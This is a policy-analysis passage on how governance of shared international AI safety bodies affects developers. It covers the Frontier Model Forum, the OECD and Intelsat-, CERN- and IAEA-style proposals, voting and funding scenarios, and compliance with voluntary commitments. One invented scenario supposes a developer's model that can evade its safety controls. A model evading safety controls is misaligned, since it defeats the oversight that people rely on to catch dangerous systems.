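Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund it. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

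That agreement is a documented change in what developers disclose, but they disclose it to each other. The Forum resembles INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, in that the companies with the most to lose from a competitor's accident fund and govern it. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not inspect what its members build, in this case their models, and no regulator backs it.

The OECD collects reports from developers on how they follow the Hiroshima code, a set of voluntary principles for advanced AI that the G7 agreed on in 2023. It opened this reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first answers that April, including some from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company decides whether to take part and writes its own answers, so governments' control of the OECD cannot ensure that the answers are complete or accurate. The framework affects companies' conduct mainly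 by getting them to disclose information, some of which was probably already public.

The International AI Safety Report is closer to the UN panel's work. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, held in the United Kingdom in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025, and the British institute supplied the secretariat. The experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, so the institute's staff supported the work without giving the British government formal control of the conclusions. Like the UN panel, the experts reviewed existing research and had no right to test models.

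### Pledges and proposals since October 2026

In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026). *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

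Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries build their own AI expertise. A UN-supported network for this purpose already has 27 centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Such centres could give poorer countries more people who can test models, though developers would still decide which unreleased models those people could test.

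The most specific pledge came from France. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that developers should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a market. Such a requirement would have more force than anything the existing shared bodies can apply, but the governments that control those markets would be the ones enforcing it.

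On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that AI developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The British institute and the UN panel would both find those reports useful, but the announcement, as reported, does not mention sharing them with other countries.

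## How would control of a shared AI safety body change what developers do?

None of today's shared bodies can give a developer orders, so even if the members of a shared AI safety body voted to publish a critical report on a new model, the developer could still release the model unchanged. A finding matters only if the developer, or someone with power over the developer, acts on it. The one with that power is usually the government of the developer's home country, which may also be the body's largest funder.

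### From a finding to a change in conduct

Several things have to happen before a reluctant developer changes what it does:

1. The body gets enough access to a model to find a problem.
2. The body publishes the finding, or at least sends it to governments.
3. A state with power over the developer adopts the finding, for example by turning it into a rule.
4. The state makes the developer face a consequence for ignoring it.
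5. The developer decides that changing its conduct costs less than the consequence.

Control rights over the body mostly affect what it looks for and whether it publishes what it finds. The consequences for developers depend on states, which could attach a condition to a developer's licence or keep a model off their markets. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could also stop a company that breaks the rules from accumulating the advanced chips it needs to train new models.

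Publicity can sometimes replace state action. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent without being ordered to, and a company may also act because it fears losing customers. But bad publicity works best when customers care about the fault. A business may keep buying a useful model even if that model could help a stranger build a weapon.

An invented example shows how much each step matters. Suppose the body finds a given problem 60% of the time and publishes half of what it finds. The state acts on 20% of published findings, and the developer then changes course 90% of the time. The chance that the problem leads to a change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 5.4%. New voting rules that guaranteed publication would double this to 10.8%. If the voting rules stayed the same but the state acted on 80% of published findings, the chance would rise to 21.6%.

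The real probabilities are not independent, because one government can affect several of them. A government that wants to protect a developer may try to block publication, then ignore the finding if it loses the vote.

### Would states enforce the findings or soften them?

The earlier evidence suggests two opposed predictions. One is that states that control a body will enforce its findings at home. This extends Kokotsis and Daniels' argument from governments' own promises to the conduct of firms. Officials who helped choose the tests and approve the report should trust the result, and they already know whom to contact in their own government.

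This enforcement prediction would fail if the officials on the body's board came from a science ministry with no power over developers, or if the country had no law that let anyone act. It could also seem correct when it was not, because states that control a body may approve only findings that match what they already planned to do. This is the objection from easy promises again.

The opposite prediction is that funders who control the body will soften its findings about their own countries' firms. A government may see a leading developer as a source of tax revenue, jobs and military advantage. That would give it some of the same reasons to want a lenient inspector that the polluting plants in Gujarat had.

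The prediction that the body would soften its findings for its main funder would fail if that funder had no major developer to protect. It could also fail if the funder were a government that wanted other countries to believe the body's findings about foreign models, since a body that always cleared its main funder's firms would soon lose credibility. A government may also want to know about dangers at home. The British institute, for example, disclosed embarrassing incidents in its own tests.

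Both predictions could be right about the same state, because a state can be strict with foreign firms and lenient with its own. A mechanism in civil aviation makes this easy. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and the US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet them. If a country does not, the regulator can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). Researchers could test for the same pattern in AI by comparing how one government responds to similar findings about domestic and foreign developers.

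### A vote on an adverse finding

Suppose five states fund a body with a budget of 100, paying 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5. The body's staff find that a model from the largest payer's leading developer can evade its safety controls. The largest payer opposes publishing the finding, and the other four states support publication. Publication needs more votes for than against.

| Decision rule | For | Against | Result | What the largest payer needs to block it |
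|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 4 | 1 | Published | Two allies |
| Votes in proportion to payment | 50 | 50 | Blocked by a tie | No allies |
| Votes by payment, with a cap of 25 for any member | 50 | 25 | Published | The member paying 20, the member paying 15, or both of the smallest |
| Staff decide | No vote | No vote | Published if staff choose to | Influence over the staff |

The model and the evidence are the same in every row. Under votes by payment, the largest payer can block publication alone, but it could not force the body to publish a finding about another country's developer if the other four objected, because that vote would also tie at 50 to 50.

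The cap's effect depends on the required majority. The supporters have 50 of the 75 capped votes, exactly two-thirds, so they would win under a rule that requires at least two-thirds but lose under one that requires more.

If the body publishes a finding under the equal or capped rule, the state with the most power over the developer will have voted against it, and so is unlikely to enforce it. The other four states can still act in their own markets, for instance by barring public agencies or banks from using the model until the developer fixes it. The effect depends on how much the developer earns in those markets, which may have little to do with how much those states pay to the body.

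### What if the largest payer threatens to leave?

Suppose the largest payer warns that it will withdraw its 50 if the finding comes out. The other four would each have to double their payments to replace the money. The table shows how much the body could spend under several funding arrangements in the three years after a withdrawal if the other four do not increase their payments. It assumes that the body can use any reserves as quickly as it needs them.

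| Funding arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments, no reserves | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly payments, reserves of 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Pledges with two years left to run | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A levy on developers that the largest payer cannot stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A levy that it can stop, with 80% of the revenue from its firms | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Reserves give the other members a year to find new money or wait for a change of government. Pledges protect the body for longer, but only if the largest payer honours them, and the United States has often fallen behind on large mandatory payments to the UN. Funding for CERN, the European physics laboratory, is unusually secure. Its treaty binds members to fund it, which has let it plan over decades, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

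A levy on AI developers' revenue could be the safest or the riskiest source of money for a shared body. Most leading developers are based in very few countries, so the money would come mainly from those countries. If their governments collected the levy, they could withhold it. A body that relied on it could then depend more on its largest payer than before.

Whether the threat works also depends on the voting rule. With equal votes, it fails unless two of the four supporters change sides. With capped votes, it works if either the member that pays 20 or the one that pays 15 changes sides. If staff make the decision, it works if the head of the body gives in, and the head's colleagues would lose their jobs if it were carried out. Giving staff control over publication therefore protects findings much better when the body also has secure funding.

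Funding can cause problems even before a body exists. In *An IAEA for AI*, an open letter to two Anthropic authors, cknoll (2026) raised the problem of paying to found an AI verification body without destroying the neutrality that would make it credible.

### How proposed bodies would share control

Proposals for new international AI bodies are often named after older organisations. Their control rules differ as much as those in the invented example, and so would their effects on developers.

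| Proposal | Who would decide | What a private developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| A joint venture modelled on Intelsat | Member states, with votes by investment | A ban on training frontier models outside the venture |
| A "CERN for AI" | Member states, in one detailed version | Mainly a new competitor or research partner |
| An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A board of states, if it copied the IAEA | Inspection, then possible action by states |
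| Certification of countries | Not settled | Loss of foreign markets if its home country failed |

#### Votes by investment

Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that members had votes based on their use of the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

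The United States still needed allies for fourteen kinds of important decision. These required its votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

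To get a quick deal, the United States had agreed to renegotiate these terms later, and from 1973 the new agreement capped its votes at 40%. The invented example's cap on any member's votes therefore has a real precedent, although the United States agreed to its cap only after it had made the early decisions that mattered most to it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. Nine founding states would invest in a joint project and stop training frontier models outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A simple majority would settle most decisions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes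 and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The 52% is based mostly on what the United States would accept. The likely alternative is that it dominates AI alone, so the proposal gives it most decisions and tries to constrain it on the largest ones. Some of the constraints are physical. All the founders' leaders could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. A majority vote could not easily remove these control rights.

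The safeguards have gaps, however. Publishing an adverse safety finding is not among the examples of major decisions. If it counted as an ordinary one, the United States could block it alone. The United States might also meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. Companies and other investors could buy 23% of the shares, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only the remaining 77%, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. It would then need only five other founders to agree.

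States outside the founding group might also refuse such unequal terms. *Who watches the watchers* warns of this with the example of India, which rejected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built a bomb and gained standing by doing so. The post adds that leaving an AI agreement would not make a state safe in the same way, because a dangerous AI system could harm people in every country. That is a good reason for states to cooperate, but it may not persuade a government that doubts the danger.

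#### A jointly funded laboratory

According to Chatham House, 23 member states fund CERN, and each sends a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a body that would also leave ultimate control with member countries. Its first members would be European states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom and Canada. Later members could join at a different tier, which would protect sensitive technology. The centre favours a legal form used for EU research partnerships because it would combine public accountability with some of the flexibility of a start-up.

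Critics object that people use the "CERN for AI" label for different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* mentions its use for a public rival to commercial developers, a model-testing institute, a way to secure European computing power and a joint project to build frontier models. The post argues that the most politically realistic version is a new laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders, which would do little for safety. It says merging the leading developers into one project would do more but is unrealistic. It concludes that the main obstacle is enforcement and political will, not a shortage of research.

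That criticism is strongest for a laboratory that builds models. A laboratory that develops tests could help regulators set better standards, and Trager and colleagues think such research bodies could complement the body they propose. But the laboratory's members would control only its own work, so even a unanimous vote to condemn a private model would not stop the developer from selling it.

Shared bodies can also be slow to set up. CERN took almost four and a half years from a speech in December 1949 to full ratification of its convention, according to Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*. Uppsala University (2026) estimates that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so AI could go through two to nine cycles in that time. But Intelsat's members signed their first agreement only two years after the US law that began the process, because there were few of them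 and they left the hardest questions for later.

#### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It reserves board seats for the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in nuclear technology, according to Trager and colleagues. Its board can report violations to the UN Security Council, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that a permanent member can use its veto there to protect itself or an ally. If an AI body relied on the Security Council in the same way, the United States and China, two of the states with the most powerful developers, would be among the states best able to block a response.

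The nuclear states also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues think the leading powers' interests in AI diverge more, which would make an AI inspectorate harder to govern. Some states might use inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets.

The nuclear model has drawn objections since it was first proposed. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Belfield later replied that the chips used to train frontier models make the comparison more reasonable than it looks. Training needs large, visible and expensive data centres. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

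Belfield therefore proposes tying inspection to the chip supply. An International AI Agency would monitor countries' regulations, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. This would bypass the Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that participating states could respond to serious or repeated violations by imposing export controls and cutting off access to shared computing power.

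Such a system would give some states influence far beyond their votes or payments. The Netherlands could have a small vote in the agency but is home to ASML, whose chip-making machines have no substitute. The threat would be least effective against the United States, which has both leading developers and a large stock of chips. Belfield also admits the case weakens if developers find ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

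Even with a good inspectorate, governments would still have to decide how to deal with a state that refuses to follow the rules, as Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. The rules may also cover only the worst risks, because members will not all accept rules on anything else. Staffing could be hard too. Uppsala University estimates that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes for one of those jobs has a reason to avoid offending a developer, whoever controls the inspectorate.

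#### Certification of countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual firms. Each country would license its own developers under international minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and regulators were good enough. Participating states would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to want strict regulation at home.

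They also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each state is tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Here, a state that failed to punish would risk losing its own certification, so enforcement would be the default. But the departure of one large market could start a wider collapse.

Certifying countries rather than developers would help keep technical secrets at home, because a national regulator would deal with the developers. It would also allow faster action than a referral to the Security Council. However, it would move the problem of softened findings from the international body to the national regulator. Because the international body would monitor firms directly only if their government asked, outsiders might have trouble noticing if a regulator went easy on the country's leading developer.

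Trager and colleagues leave the voting rule open. They list weighted votes, permanent board seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence, since those states might otherwise stay out. They also want seats for states without advanced AI, technical experts and civil society. The hardest vote would be one to remove certification from a country with leading developers, because the other members would lose access to models their own businesses use. They might hesitate even if they had enough votes.

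Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure changes what states do. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that do not meet them. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But these figures measure government action, and it is much harder to tell whether money laundering fell. An AI body could similarly get states to pass the right laws without making any model safer.

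#### A US-led forum

OpenAI has proposed a less detailed arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in May 2026 that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

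"US-led" could mean that the United States has a majority of the votes, a veto or just the chair, and the difference would matter a lot to China. If the United States had a majority, China might pay for a body it could not influence, as in Kirton's footnote about UNESCO. It might also worry that the forum would treat American developers more leniently. Smaller states might still join to get access to American technology, and a developer in one of those states could then lose that access if it ignored the forum's standards.

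### Do developers keep voluntary promises?

Until a body has such powers, its influence depends heavily on what developers are willing to do. The best test is the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including protecting models from theft, testing them for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations.

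They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
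| The other ten | 40.7% |
| Highest: OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Lowest: Apple | 13.3% |

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without image or sound models passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

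The scores mostly measure whether companies showed the public that they had acted. A company could keep its promise and still score low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did other things that worked against them, so a high score does not prove safer conduct.

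The Forum's results are weak evidence that developers behave better when they run a shared body themselves, because its members are also among the largest AI companies and all six were in the first group to sign the commitments. Inflection, the only other company in that group, scored 36.7%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. But one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from that of size. The Forum has published technical guidance that may help its members keep their promises. Membership also directly helped some companies earn one of the 30 points, which was given for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks.

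Sharing non-public information with the government had one of the lowest scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because they had agreements that let the US institute test their models.

Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. They recommended more precise commitments and public reports, six months after signing, on what companies did differently because of their promises. If the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord followed this advice, they would publish such reports by the end of March 2027.

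This evidence doesn't show how a change in control would affect what developers do. All 16 companies made promises to the same government, so there was no comparison with a shared body that had a different voting rule. The G7 studies compare bodies with different voting rules, but they score governments rather than developers. To study the effect on developers, researchers would need similar findings from bodies with different control rules, and would then need to track what each developer did after publication.
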